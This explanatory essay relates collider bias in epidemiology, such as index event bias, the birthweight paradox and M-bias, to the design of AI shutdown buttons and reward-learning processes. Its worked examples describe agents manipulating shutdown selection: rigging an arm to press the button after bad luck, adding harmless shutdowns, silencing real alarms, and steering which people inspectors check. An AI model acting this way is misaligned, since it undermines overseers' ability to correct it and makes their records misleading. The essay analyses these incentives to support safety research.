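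The proviso matters because of a theorem in the 2020 paper. If one may choose a new set of possible worlds, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities for everything the agent might observe and the same best policy. The follow-up post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* constructs such a process for the career example by adding a ghost. The ghost already has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but the ghost's opinion is now a background fact that determines the answer.

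Suppose it is predetermined whether the button will go down, and that if the agent builds the arm, the coin always lands to match. The table above would be the same. The process would count as uninfluenceable, but the agent would still get 7.5 by building the arm. This is an odd belief about coins, but an agent that manages the news acts as if it held it. So the condition blocks sorting only for an agent with a correct causal model, in which the arm cannot affect the coin.

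The two cases can be told apart in practice by what happens when the agent learns something new. The follow-up post points out that an unriggable but influenceable process usually becomes riggable. A child who finds the mother's diary may come to think that she is more likely than the father to answer "banker", and can then steer the result by choosing whom to ask. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, the odds change equally for both parents. In the coin example, an agent that learns that the first coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time can lower the chance of a press from 50 to 40 per cent by building the arm. A process that remains unriggable after any such discovery is uninfluenceable.

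Even then, the agent can raise the covariance by changing how much reward the functions give. If a background fact settles whether anyone will press, the agent can prefer gambles that give high reward under U_N only in the worlds without a press. This is often sensible because U_N has no weight in the other worlds, just as a farmer might sensibly buy insurance that pays out only in years without rain. The condition also doesn't ensure that the functions are good. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader describes an agent whose reward is always the amount its human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change which function applies, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

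### Effective disbelief

The same gap affects effective disbelief. An agent that behaves as if a press were impossible ranks its actions by

E[U_N · 1[S = 0]] / P(S = 0).

An agent that receives a constant c after a press ranks them by

c · P(S = 1) + E[U_N · 1[S = 0]].

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two rankings agree if no action can change the chance of a press, because c · P(S = 1) and P(S = 0) are then fixed.

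The press in the coin example is unriggable, so the theorem applies. Among the cases without a press, U_N averages 5 if the second coin decides and 10 if the agent builds the arm. An agent with effective disbelief in the press therefore builds the arm. An agent that actually believed a press was impossible would see no use for the arm and would value both options at 5. The effective disbelief described by the theorem comes from conditioning on S = 0, which leaves the path through the collider open.

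Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the technique to the wristband robot by counting its rewards only when staff check the attendee. The robot then acts as if staff checked everyone. Among the checked attendees, giving wristbands based on looks earns 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 on average, while giving them to everyone earns 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The robot therefore chooses the first policy.

This works because staff choose whom to check at random. Suppose the robot could steer them towards people who look adult, without changing the number of checks. Two-thirds of the people they checked would then be adults, and the robot's average would rise to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The robot could also give wristbands to people who look under age without losing reward, because nobody would check them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition of a different method, the causal counterfactual, requires the event to be independent of the reward,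 which would rule out this steering.

### Presses that ought to follow the facts

A ban on every correlation between the button and luck would also ban good supervision. People want a shutdown button so they can press it when things are going badly, and pressing it at random would be of little use to them. The design in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) depends on this correlation, since its robot treats a press as evidence about what the human wants.

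Carey and Everitt call a human "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect less utility from letting the system continue than from stopping it. A badly informed person can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, while someone who knows more about the system's plans can be vigilant with fewer requests. An agent that keeps people informed therefore makes their requests match the facts more closely, which is what its designers want.

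The covariance does not distinguish honestly showing the programmers the coin from using the arm. Suppose the programmers cannot see the coin and press the button at random half the time, which gives the agent 5. If the agent shows them the coin and they stop the project after tails, it earns 7.5, the same as with the arm. Uninfluenceability doesn't distinguish them either, since it rejects both. In a world where the coin lands tails and the uninformed programmers would not have pressed the button, showing them the coin changes which function applies.

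Informative and engineered selection differ in who decides which facts lead to a press. Selection is informative when people press according to their own standards and the agent at most helps them see the situation accurately. It is engineered when the agent chooses which circumstances lead to a press, whether by using a machine or by manipulating people.

One can test for the difference by supposing that the programmers instead think heads is the bad result, because such a high score makes them suspect a mistake in U_N. If the agent shows them the coin, they press on heads and the agent earns only 2.5. It earns 5 by keeping quiet and 7.5 by using the arm. Honest reporting would now produce the opposite presses, as it should, while the arm would still press after tails.

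The test also shows that an agent maximising the plain mixture has no general reason to inform anyone. Such an agent shows people the coin when it expects their reaction to raise its score and hides it otherwise, so it can use even a true report to engineer the selection. A positive covariance is therefore a reason to examine how the press came about, but it isn't enough to show a fault.

### What would have happened under a default policy

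Designers can make any selection process uninfluenceable by giving the agent the objective that the process would have selected if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone wrote there an hour ago cannot change what was written. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note does not affect its goal.

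In what Armstrong and O'Rourke call the "policy counterfactual", designers choose a default policy. For each possible starting state, the agent works out how likely the selection event would be under that policy, then averages these probabilities using its current beliefs about the starting state. The wristband robot's default is to ask everyone for identification. If it always did this, a person would have a wristband exactly when they were an adult, so the robot estimates the probability that the person is an adult. The robot doesn't have to follow the default, which would earn it −1 on average. It gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes to be adults, and handing out extra wristbands no longer increases what it expects to earn from serving drinks.

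Armstrong and colleagues also tested the method on the career example. They put an agent in a small grid, with the father one square away, the mother two squares away in the other direction, and the rewards for banking and medicine on either side. Each move cost 0.1. An agent that had asked nobody counted the two functions as equally likely. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The agents learned by trial and error, and the researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. The policies they learned have these expected rewards, judged by the mother's answer:

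| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent even chances | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, with equal chances | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was sure to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walked over to ask her, because only her spoken answer could select the banker function. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", it avoided them and took the banker's money, giving itself a score of 4.9. When the answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer.

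That last comparison depends on the default, because the parent asked by default is the one whose answer counts as correct. Someone has to choose that parent beforehand. The ordinary agent does badly with independent answers only because the researchers chose the mother. If they had chosen the father, the ordinary agent's policy would have been worth 5.2.

The policy counterfactual has a more serious drawback for a shutdown button, because the agent responds to a hypothetical press. Suppose the default is to do nothing, but the agent causes an accident and people press the button. If the agent had done nothing, there would have been no accident and people would not have pressed, so the agent carries on. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable when people want the event to give them actual control.

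Later work finds similar trade-offs when the objective comes from a person's changing wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives for an AI that can influence what people want. One of them, much like the policy counterfactual, judges the AI by the wishes people would have had without it. In one example, Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. He would keep this dream without the AI, so the AI pushes him into poetry. He then hates the life, but the objective doesn't count that because he would never have felt this way without the AI.

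A stricter objective forbids the AI to make any change to how wishes develop, and in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Thorstad similarly thinks that designs meant to solve the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance.

Uninfluenceability is also hard to set up. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must specify a great deal rigorously in advance. Even the rule "ask a parent" needs exact definitions of "ask" and "parent". Yet a shutdown button is meant to let programmers correct their earlier mistakes.

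## Index event bias and the birthweight paradox, and their counterparts in agents

Designers who cannot make a selection process uninfluenceable need to recognise collider bias in an agent's records or in the score the agent is trying to raise. Epidemiologists have had to recognise it for decades. Among people who have already had a heart attack, a known cause of heart attacks looks harmless, which resembles judging an agent by the cases where nobody pressed the button. Smoking during pregnancy also seems to protect underweight babies. That puzzle resembles judging an agent by the cases where somebody pressed it.

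### Risk factors after a first heart attack

In studies of recurrent disease, a well-established risk factor often seems to have little influence on whether the disease comes back. *Index event bias* (Smits, van Kuijk and colleagues, 2013) attributes this to how researchers select patients, as Dahabreh and Kent had two years earlier. The "index event" is the first heart attack or stroke, which brings a patient into the study. It is a collider because it has other causes besides the risk factor.

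In another hypothetical town of 10,000 people, half the residents smoke. One person in five has weak arteries, among smokers and non-smokers alike. Smoking makes both a first and a second heart attack more likely for everyone.

| | People | Risk of a first attack | First attacks | Risk of a second attack | Second attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, weak arteries | 1,000 | 24% | 240 | 45% | 108 |
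| Smokers, sound arteries | 4,000 | 6% | 240 | 15% | 36 |
| Non-smokers, weak arteries | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Non-smokers, sound arteries | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 10% | 4 |

In the whole town, 9.6 per cent of smokers and 4.8 per cent of non-smokers have a first attack. Among the patients, 30 per cent of smokers (144 of 480) and 35 per cent of non-smokers (84 of 240) have a second attack. The smoking patients have the lower rate because only half of them have weak arteries, compared with 200 of the 240 non-smoking patients. A doctor who saw only patients might conclude that smoking protects the heart. If smoking added 10 percentage points to the risk of a second attack instead of 5, both groups would have a rate of 35 per cent and smoking would look harmless.

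In a numerical example by Smits and colleagues, risk factors that are unrelated in the population become inversely related among patients, and the unadjusted link between a risk factor and recurrence shrinks towards zero. In the invented town, that link even reverses.

Quitting would still help every patient in the town. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that an estimate with this bias does not describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one it came from. So the 30 and 35 per cent figures do not show the effect of quitting, even among heart patients.

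The association among patients can still be useful for prediction. About a quarter of adults have a patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart. In the general population it is unrelated to other risk factors for stroke, but among people who have had a stroke with no obvious cause, those with the opening tend to lack the usual risk factors. *RoPE Score Detail*, an appendix from a stroke research project, attributes this association to index event bias and describes how the project used it to predict which patients have the opening. Using a collider for prediction in this way is sound, but it would be unsound to infer from the association that the opening keeps blood pressure down.

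### Genetic studies of patients

Geneticists face the same problem when they study how a disease progresses rather than who gets it. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants associated with a disease. To study progression, researchers have to separate people by whether they have the disease, and *An application of the MR-Horse method to reduce selection bias* (2025) therefore considers the bias hard to remove by design. Flanders, Eldridge and McClellan (2014) had already made a stronger claim in *A Nearly Unavoidable Mechanism for Collider Bias with Index-Event Studies*.

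The size of the bias varies widely. Simulations of coronary heart disease suggested that it would usually be under 10 per cent unless a variant had an unrealistically strong effect on the first event. *Adjustment for index event bias in genome-wide association studies of subsequent events* (2019) confirms that it is small for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, a strong genetic effect on who gets the disease appears to create enough bias to reverse the effect on survival. *Estimating Causal Effects on a Disease Progression Trait Using Bivariate Mendelian Randomisation* (2024) reports this pattern for the gene MUC5B, which greatly raises the risk of the disease but appears to have a much weaker or even reversed effect afterwards.

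The other causes also affect the size of the bias. *Limited overlap between genetic effects on disease susceptibility and disease survival* (2025) describes simulations with a non-genetic risk factor that affects both onset and progression. The measured genetic effects were further from the true ones when this shared factor accounted for more of the risk. In the invented town, the shared factor is weak arteries.

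These errors can lead to bad medical advice. An early draft of one study linked genes for higher vitamin D levels to a higher risk of COVID-19, which suggested that vitamin D supplements might be harmful. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* (2026) explains that the comparison was between people in hospital with COVID-19 and infected people who were not in hospital, so everyone in it had already caught the disease. The paper also gives cases where index event bias is present but hardly changes the findings, such as the effect of body mass index on COVID-19.

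Researchers can look for the bias by testing for an association that could not be causal. A person's genes do not determine their age, so a variant that predicts age among patients suggests that selection has linked the two. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias in genetic and Mendelian randomisation* (2023) applies this test to 11,085 UK Biobank participants who had had heart attacks, and finds an association with age on chromosome 5. The test works only if age affects who gets the disease, and it may miss the association in a small sample. Statistical corrections exist, but all have weaknesses.

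### A log of the episodes that survived

An agent can acquire index event bias from its training data without building an arm or receiving any compensation. Suppose designers train an agent on a log of past episodes, but first delete every episode in which someone pressed the button, because U_N no longer applied and there was no normal payoff to record. The log then contains only cases with S = 0.

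In each episode, the agent acted either boldly or cautiously. Luck was good half the time. The episode later yielded 10 if luck was good and 0 if it was bad, whichever way the agent had acted. Supervisors always left cautious episodes alone, but they stopped a bold episode as soon as they saw that luck was bad.

| | Episodes | Episodes in the log | Average payoff in the log | Average payoff over all episodes |
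|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 500 | 250 | 10 | 5 |
| Cautious | 500 | 500 | 5 | 5 |

In the last column, each stopped episode has the value it would have yielded if it had continued. An agent that learns from the log will act boldly, and supervisors will then stop it half the time. It would act boldly even if doing so used up 3 units, because bold episodes would average 7 in the log and still look better than cautious ones, although their true average would be 2.

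The bias is largest when supervisors do their job perfectly and stop every unlucky bold episode, and it shrinks as they miss more. If they stop half of these episodes, the bold episodes in the log average 6.7, and if they stop only one in ten, the average is 5.3.

The agent's case closely resembles that of the heart patients. Boldness corresponds to smoking, luck to the state of the arteries, staying in the log to having a first attack, and the payoff to having a second. Smoking brings people into the study while boldness removes episodes from the log, but the effect is the same. On average, smokers in the study have healthier arteries than the nonsmokers in it, and bold episodes left in the log had better luck than cautious ones. Designers could also use the geneticists' test. If the log records the weather, and the weather affects luck, then bold episodes in the log will have had better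 weather than cautious ones. Boldness cannot change the weather, so the difference must come from selection.

The medical and agent examples differ in which cases matter. A cardiologist treats people who have already had a heart attack, so the question is about those patients, and the difficulty is comparing ones who are otherwise similar. The agent chooses between boldness and caution before supervisors have either stopped the episode or let it continue, so it needs the average over all the episodes it might start, including those that supervisors would stop.

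The agent's choices also change its future data, unlike the smokers' choices in a one-off study. The first log contains 750 episodes with an average payoff of 6.7. If the agent then acts boldly every time, only 500 of the next 1,000 episodes will remain in the log, with an average payoff of 10. Designers who look only at the average will see it rise by about half, although nothing has improved and supervisors are pressing the button twice as often.

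### Underweight babies of mothers who smoked

Jacob Yerushalmy, a researcher at Berkeley, described the birthweight paradox in 1971. Downey reviews Yerushalmy's data on about 13,000 babies born near San Francisco between 1960 and 1967 in *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*. Smokers' babies were about 6 per cent lighter on average and about twice as likely to weigh less than 2,500 grams, the usual threshold for low birthweight. Among babies below the threshold, 174 per 1,000 died in their first month, compared with 7.8 per 1,000 among the rest.

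One would therefore expect many more deaths among smokers' babies. But among white mothers' babies, the death rates were nearly equal, at 11.3 per 1,000 for smokers and 11.0 for non-smokers. Among the low-weight babies, 114 per 1,000 died if the mother smoked and 218 if she did not. Yerushalmy thought these findings counted against the idea that smoking interferes with fetal development.

In Yerushalmy's data, the death rates for smokers' and nonsmokers' babies crossed at about 3,000 grams, above which smokers' babies did worse. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* (2017) lists similar crossings when researchers compare twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, and women with high blood pressure with other women. Yerushalmy also found one when he compared short mothers with tall ones. Short mothers' babies were twice as likely to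 be underweight, but their underweight babies died about half as often as tall mothers' underweight babies. It is unlikely that all these factors protect small babies.

Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán offered an explanation in 2006, using three million US births from 1991. Downey repeated their analysis and then applied it to births from 2018. The table gives deaths in the first year of life per 1,000 babies.

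| | Smokers' babies | Non-smokers' babies | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All babies, 1991 | 11.9 | 7.7 | 1.54 |
| Low-weight babies, 1991 | 60.1 | 74.9 | 0.80 |
| All babies, 2018 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 2.08 |
| Low-weight babies, 2018 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 0.96 |

In 1991, smokers' babies were 54 per cent more likely to die than non-smokers' babies overall, but 20 per cent less likely among those under 2,500 grams. In the original analysis, the mortality ratio for these low-weight babies was 0.79.

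Low birthweight is a collider because smoking can cause it, and so can a birth defect or malnutrition, which are much more dangerous to the baby. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking may well explain the low weight, but if she didn't, there must be another cause, which may be one of the more dangerous ones. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (2017) quotes this reasoning from a review of the paradox by VanderWeele, who concludes that comparing the two groups of small babies is unfair unless researchers control for the other causes of low birthweight. Controlling for everything that affects both smoking and infant death isn't enough, because the bias comes from causes shared by birthweight and death.

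Downey illustrates this with a doctor who worries on learning that a baby is underweight, then hears that the mother is very short and gave birth in Santa Fe, at an altitude of 2,200 metres. Both facts help explain the low weight without implying much danger, so the doctor can relax a little. Hearing that the mother smoked would be reassuring for the same reason. But a woman who took up smoking to give her doctor a less alarming explanation for a small baby would be managing the news, because she would reassure the doctor without making the baby any safer.

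### Testing the explanation, and its rival

If dangerous hidden causes produce the paradox, it should weaken when researchers exclude the babies affected by them. Yerushalmy's own data already contained some evidence for this explanation, since 147 per 1,000 of the non-smokers' low-weight babies had birth defects, compared with 72 per 1,000 of the smokers'. Downey removed babies with recorded defects from the 1991 data and found that, among those weighing between 1,000 and 2,500 grams, smokers' babies died 8 per cent more often than non-smokers'.

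This is good evidence for the collider explanation, though it makes the explanation look slightly stronger than it is. The original comparison included babies under 1,000 grams and the new one leaves them out, so it is safer to compare babies of similar weight. When babies with recorded defects were included, smokers' babies had lower death rates in all four weight bands between 1,000 and 2,000 grams. When they were excluded, smokers' babies had lower rates in only two of the four bands, and those gaps had shrunk from about 10 per cent to about 7 and from 9 to 4. Defects therefore account for part of the reversal, and other, unrecorded causes may account for the rest.

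Downey considers the paradox gone by 2018, because smokers' babies had higher death rates in every weight band from 1,000 grams up. But when all low-weight babies were pooled, smokers' babies still had a slightly lower death rate. This may be because a smaller share of them were extremely small, which would also make the two pooled groups hard to compare.

A rival account attributes the crossing curves to the denominator used in the death rates. Death rates for early births usually divide deaths by the number of babies born at that stage of pregnancy. Supporters of the "fetuses-at-risk" approach instead divide by all pregnancies still under way at that stage, and the curves then no longer cross. *Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019) tries to reconcile the two methods. It attributes the crossing to birth rates that rise earlier in pregnancy in high-risk groups, so that their early births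 include more babies who are not in serious trouble, which makes the death rate per birth look low.

The denominator matters in the 1991 data too. About 11.4 per cent of smokers' babies were underweight, compared with 6.4 per cent of non-smokers'. Multiplying each share by the death rate among those underweight babies gives 6.9 deaths per 1,000 births for smokers and 4.8 for non-smokers. Smokers lost more underweight babies per 1,000 births, but so many more of their babies were underweight that the death rate within that group was lower than for non-smokers.

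The two accounts seem to merge here, since in both the mix of cases among small or early babies depends on the mother. They differ mainly in the remedy, which is either to measure the missing causes or to count a different population. Neither supports the idea that smoking protects babies.

Preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, often leads doctors to deliver a baby early. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) explains that preeclampsia can appear to protect the baby when researchers try to separate the harm it does from the harm done by early birth.

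### Harmless shutdowns

The birthweight paradox has a counterpart when designers judge an agent by the average loss in cases where someone presses the shutdown button. They might choose this measure because they want shutdowns to go smoothly, or because they investigate only incidents that end in a shutdown.

Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 100 in 10 per cent of worlds and is the only reason anyone presses the shutdown button. The press comes too late to reduce the damage. The average loss given shutdown is then 100. If the agent arranges for the button to be pressed in a further 40 per cent of worlds, all of them harmless, the average falls to 0.1 × 100 / 0.5 = 20, even though the disasters are as frequent and as harmful as before.

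| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Average loss given shutdown | Average loss over all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Prevents half of the disasters | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Halves the damage from every disaster | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Adds harmless shutdowns in 40% of worlds | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| Adds them, and stops people from pressing in half of the disasters | 45% | 11 | 10 |

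Preventing half of the disasters does not lower the agent's average loss given shutdown, because the remaining shutdowns are as bad as before. Halving the damage lowers the average, but less than adding false alarms does. The best plan in the table by this measure also silences real alarms. If the agent silenced all the real alarms and kept the false ones, the average would be zero.

This incentive affects agents whose designers score shutdowns separately. It does not affect the compensated agent of Soares and colleagues, because the penalty in its compensation cancels whatever the agent expects to gain after a button press.

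Harmless shutdowns act like smokers' babies in the low-weight group. Both add less severe cases to the group, so the average improves although nobody is better off. The diagrams also match, since the false alarms and the disaster both cause a press, and the disaster causes the loss. In either case, an analyst can avoid the error by counting the total. Over all worlds, the loss stays at 10 with or without the false alarms, and among all babies, smokers' babies die more often.

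The agent's case differs from the birthweight paradox in three ways. Smoking harms babies, so the extra cases it adds to the low-weight group come with extra deaths. The agent's false alarms cause no disasters, only interruptions, which may make them easier to overlook. Low birthweight may also endanger a baby directly, whereas a press in this example has no effect on the damage. Finally, nobody smokes to improve the statistics for underweight babies, but if designers score an agent on average loss given shutdown, it has an incentive to add harmless shutdowns.

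### Is the bias large enough to matter?

Even when collider bias could produce a paradox, something else may have produced it. Epidemiologists have argued about this most over the "obesity paradox", the finding that among patients with heart failure, coronary artery disease or type 2 diabetes, obese people seem to live longer than others. The collider explanation is that obesity is one cause of these diseases, so patients who are not obese are more likely to have another cause, such as smoking, that shortens their lives.

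Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, tested whether collider bias could plausibly reverse a real effect. Their model has four yes-or-no variables. Obesity and an unmeasured factor both affect whether someone has diabetes, and both can affect whether the person dies. They looked only at people with diabetes and varied the strength of each link from an odds ratio of about 1/20 to about 20.

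They found that obesity can look protective even when it has no effect on death, but the apparent protection is usually slight. For example, if each link in the biasing path has an odds ratio of 2.7, the odds ratio between obesity and death among diabetics is about 0.95 instead of 1. The links had to be much stronger to reverse a true odds ratio of 2.7. Even when each link had an odds ratio of 20, the measured odds ratio fell just below 1, to about 0.96.

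Sperrin and colleagues conclude that a reversal requires either a true effect too small to matter much or an unmeasured factor so strong that researchers would probably have noticed it. They also point out that some studies find a similar protective effect of obesity in the general population, where people are not selected by disease. Other possible explanations are that body fat helps patients through periods of poor nutrition, that severe illness made some of the thinner patients lose weight, and that doctors diagnose obese people earlier.

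Others give the bias a larger role. Banack and Kaufman judged a reversal plausible in a similar analysis of heart patients, though they also needed strong links. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* (2016) compares their work with that of Sperrin and colleagues but does not decide between them. *Association of body mass index and long-term mortality in patients* (2023) reports an obesity paradox and suggests that collider bias may partly explain it, because the paradox appears less often in general populations than among patients. That is hard to reconcile with the general-population evidence that Sperrin and colleagues cite. *Reverse epidemiology of obesity paradox* (2024) repeats Sperrin and colleagues' conclusion that the bias cannot be the whole explanation, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence for obesity.

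The argument is less convincing as a general rule. Researchers should not miss a factor like birth defects, which strongly affect both a baby's weight and its chance of survival. Yet Yerushalmy had the figures for them in his own tables and still missed the explanation. In the lung disease study, a single strong cause of selection also appears to have been enough for a reversal.

### When an optimiser picks the selection rule

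Findings about the usual size of collider bias come from cases where nobody designed the selection to produce bias. Diseases have many causes, most of them weak, and the resulting biases may push an estimate up or down. An agent that can influence the button has no reason to limit its influence to typical strengths, and it will choose the direction that raises its score.

The coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and an agent evaluates its prospects using only the cases without a press. In this example, the overall chance of a press is always one half, and only the link between tails and a press varies.

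| Odds ratio between tails and a press | Press after heads | Press after tails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 2.7 | 38% | 62% | 6.2 |
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 8.2 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 10 |

The strongest link that Sperrin and colleagues considered was an odds ratio of 20, and few causes of disease come close to that. The mechanical arm creates a stronger link with a sensor and a lever. The agent can also raise the stakes, as it did by buying the lottery ticket, whereas nature limits how lucky a patient can be.

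Optimisation also makes rare errors important. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans. It scores 999 correctly, and the best of these is worth 6. The last plan is worth 2, but it includes an arm that raises its score to 10. The average error over all plans is 0.008, which an auditor who sampled plans at random would probably dismiss. But the agent chooses the last plan, so the error in the plan it carries out is 8.

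The work on obesity is therefore most reassuring about agents with little influence over the button, or about logs that designers collected before any agent learned from them. If supervisors stop one unlucky bold episode in ten, the log overstates the value of boldness by only about 0.3. But if some bold actions alarm supervisors more than others when luck is bad, more of their unlucky episodes will be missing from the log, and their averages will be higher. An agent trained on the log will favor those actions, and the bias can grow with each round of training from 0.3 towards 5.

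## When actions are only observed: M-bias and evidential decision theory

In the log of bold and cautious episodes, boldness itself made supervisors press the button. A log can also mislead an agent whose actions had no influence on the button at all. This happens when one hidden cause affected both the action and the press, while another affected both the press and the payoff. Epidemiologists call the error M-bias, because the diagram looks like a letter M with the hidden causes at its two peaks:

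```
  hidden cause 1                   hidden cause 2
     │        └────► measured ◄────┘        │
     ▼               variable               ▼
 treatment                               outcome
```

The measured variable in the middle affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Researchers may still want to adjust for it, which means comparing treated and untreated people with the same value of it and averaging the comparisons. But it is a collider, so adjusting for it opens the path between treatment and outcome.

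Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, gives the example of seat belts in studies of smoking. Wearing a seat belt has no effect on smoking or the lungs, but it reflects a person's attitudes to social norms and health. One attitude may influence whether the person smokes, and the other the risk of lung disease.

Suppose a town has 4,000 adults, and smoking does not harm their lungs. Half respect social norms and, independently, half look after their health, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 people. Twenty per cent of those who respect norms smoke, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Lung disease affects 10 per cent of those who look after their health and 30 per cent of those who don't. Ninety per cent of people with both attitudes wear seat belts, as do 50 per cent of people with one and 10 per cent of people with neither.

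| | People | Smokers | Lung disease, smokers | Lung disease, non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear seat belts | 2,000 | 640 | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| Do not | 2,000 | 960 | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 1,600 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Comparing all smokers with all non-smokers gives the correct result. After adjustment for seat-belt use, smoking appears to protect the lungs slightly, both among people who wear seat belts and among those who don't. A smoker who wears a seat belt probably doesn't do so out of respect for norms, so concern for health is the more likely reason.

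### The dispute over adjusting for everything

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether M-bias should change what researchers do. In 2007 Donald Rubin published a paper in *Statistics in Medicine* on making observational studies resemble randomised trials by comparing treated and untreated people with similar propensity scores. A person's propensity score is their estimated probability of receiving the treatment, given what researchers measured before treatment.

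Ian Shrier wrote to the journal in 2008 to ask whether this could increase bias. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that it could. He described the M as an extreme example, because the crude comparison is unbiased and using the scores introduces bias. Matching on the scores balances the variables that researchers measured but can unbalance the hidden ones.

Letters from Shrier, Arvid Sjölander and Pearl appeared in 2009, and Rubin rejected all three. According to Pearl, Rubin argued that researchers using Bayesian statistics should condition on everything they observe, and called leaving a variable out "nonscientific ad hockery". Rubin also thought M-bias was rare and compared it to balancing a cone on its tip.

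Pearl replied that Bayesians should also use what they know about causes. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.75 if they match. Anyone who knows how coins work can treat the coins as independent without recording the bell. Pearl conceded that a pure M may be rare, but argued that many variables contain a smaller one because they reflect several hidden factors. Vocabulary was part of the trouble. Gelman (2009), a statistician and former student of Rubin, wrote that notions like the "collider of an M-structure" remained "completely opaque" to him.

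Pearl was right that adjustment adds bias in an exact M. Ding and Miratrix (2014), who generally favor adjustment, agree in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* but dispute how much this matters.

### How large M-bias is

Ding and Miratrix study a model in which every effect is linear and every variable has a variance of 1. Treatment has no effect on the outcome, but after adjustment it appears to have an effect of size

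|abcd| / (1 − (ab)²).

Here a and b are the strengths of the links from the first hidden cause to the treatment and the measured variable, and c and d are the strengths of the links from the second hidden cause to the measured variable and the outcome. Because the formula multiplies four numbers below 1, the bias is usually tiny. It is 0.0016 if every link is 0.2, and 0.008 if every link is 0.3. It reaches 0.32 if every link is 0.7, which is close to the maximum the model allows when all four are equal.

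Ding and Miratrix cite an earlier analysis by Greenland, which also found that collider bias between yes-or-no variables tends to be small. Liu and colleagues (2012) simulated large studies under 178 scenarios in *Implications of M bias in epidemiologic studies*. M-bias shifted the estimated effect by only 2 to 5 per cent in realistic scenarios, but by more than 15 per cent when a hidden cause multiplied the risk of the measured variable by eight or more.

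Leaving a variable out can cause more bias than adjusting for it. If the measured variable also affects both treatment and outcome, it is a common cause as well as a collider, and the diagram looks like a butterfly. With all six links at 0.2, Ding and Miratrix find a bias of 0.056 without adjustment and 0.0017 with it. Adjustment also usually helps if the two hidden causes are correlated. The two attitudes behind seat-belt use may well be correlated, since income and family background could affect both.

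In *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, Pearl (2015) accepted their analysis but still expected indiscriminate adjustment to introduce appreciable bias. In *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, Thoemmes (2015) examined a wider range of cases and found some in which adjusting and not adjusting were equally risky. In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) agreed that the bias is likely to be large in a nearly deterministic system, but said such systems are fairly rare in the social sciences. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) likewise reports that M-bias may not be serious in practice unless the dependencies are strong and non-linear.

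The formula also helps explain why the mechanical arm does so much damage. When an action directly affects the collider, no first hidden cause weakens the connection, which amounts to setting a = 1. With the other three links at 0.3, this raises the bias from 0.008 to 0.030. The arm's other links are also far stronger than 0.3, because it always presses on tails.

### Nervous operators

Researchers can avoid the M-bias that comes from adjusting for a variable by not adjusting for it, but M-bias can also come from the choice of whom to study. *Complementary strengths* gives the example of a study of whether premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes. The study included only children whose mothers did not have diabetes. A mother's social and economic position may affect both her own diabetes and the chance of a premature birth, and her genes may affect both her own diabetes and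 her child's. Restricting the study to non-diabetic mothers therefore links premature birth to the child's diabetes.

An agent's log can have the same structure. In this invented example, operators tell the agent how to act in each of 1,000 episodes. Half the episodes have nervous operators, who order caution 80 per cent of the time, and half have relaxed operators, who order it 20 per cent of the time. Luck is good in half of each group. An episode yields 10 if luck is good and 0 if it is bad, however the agent acts. Nervous operators press the shutdown button whenever luck turns bad, and relaxed ones never press it. Mood therefore affects both what the agent does and which utility function applies:

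```
A (action) ◄─── mood ───► S (selection event) ◄─── L (luck) ───► U (utility)
```

As before, the designers delete every episode in which someone pressed the button.

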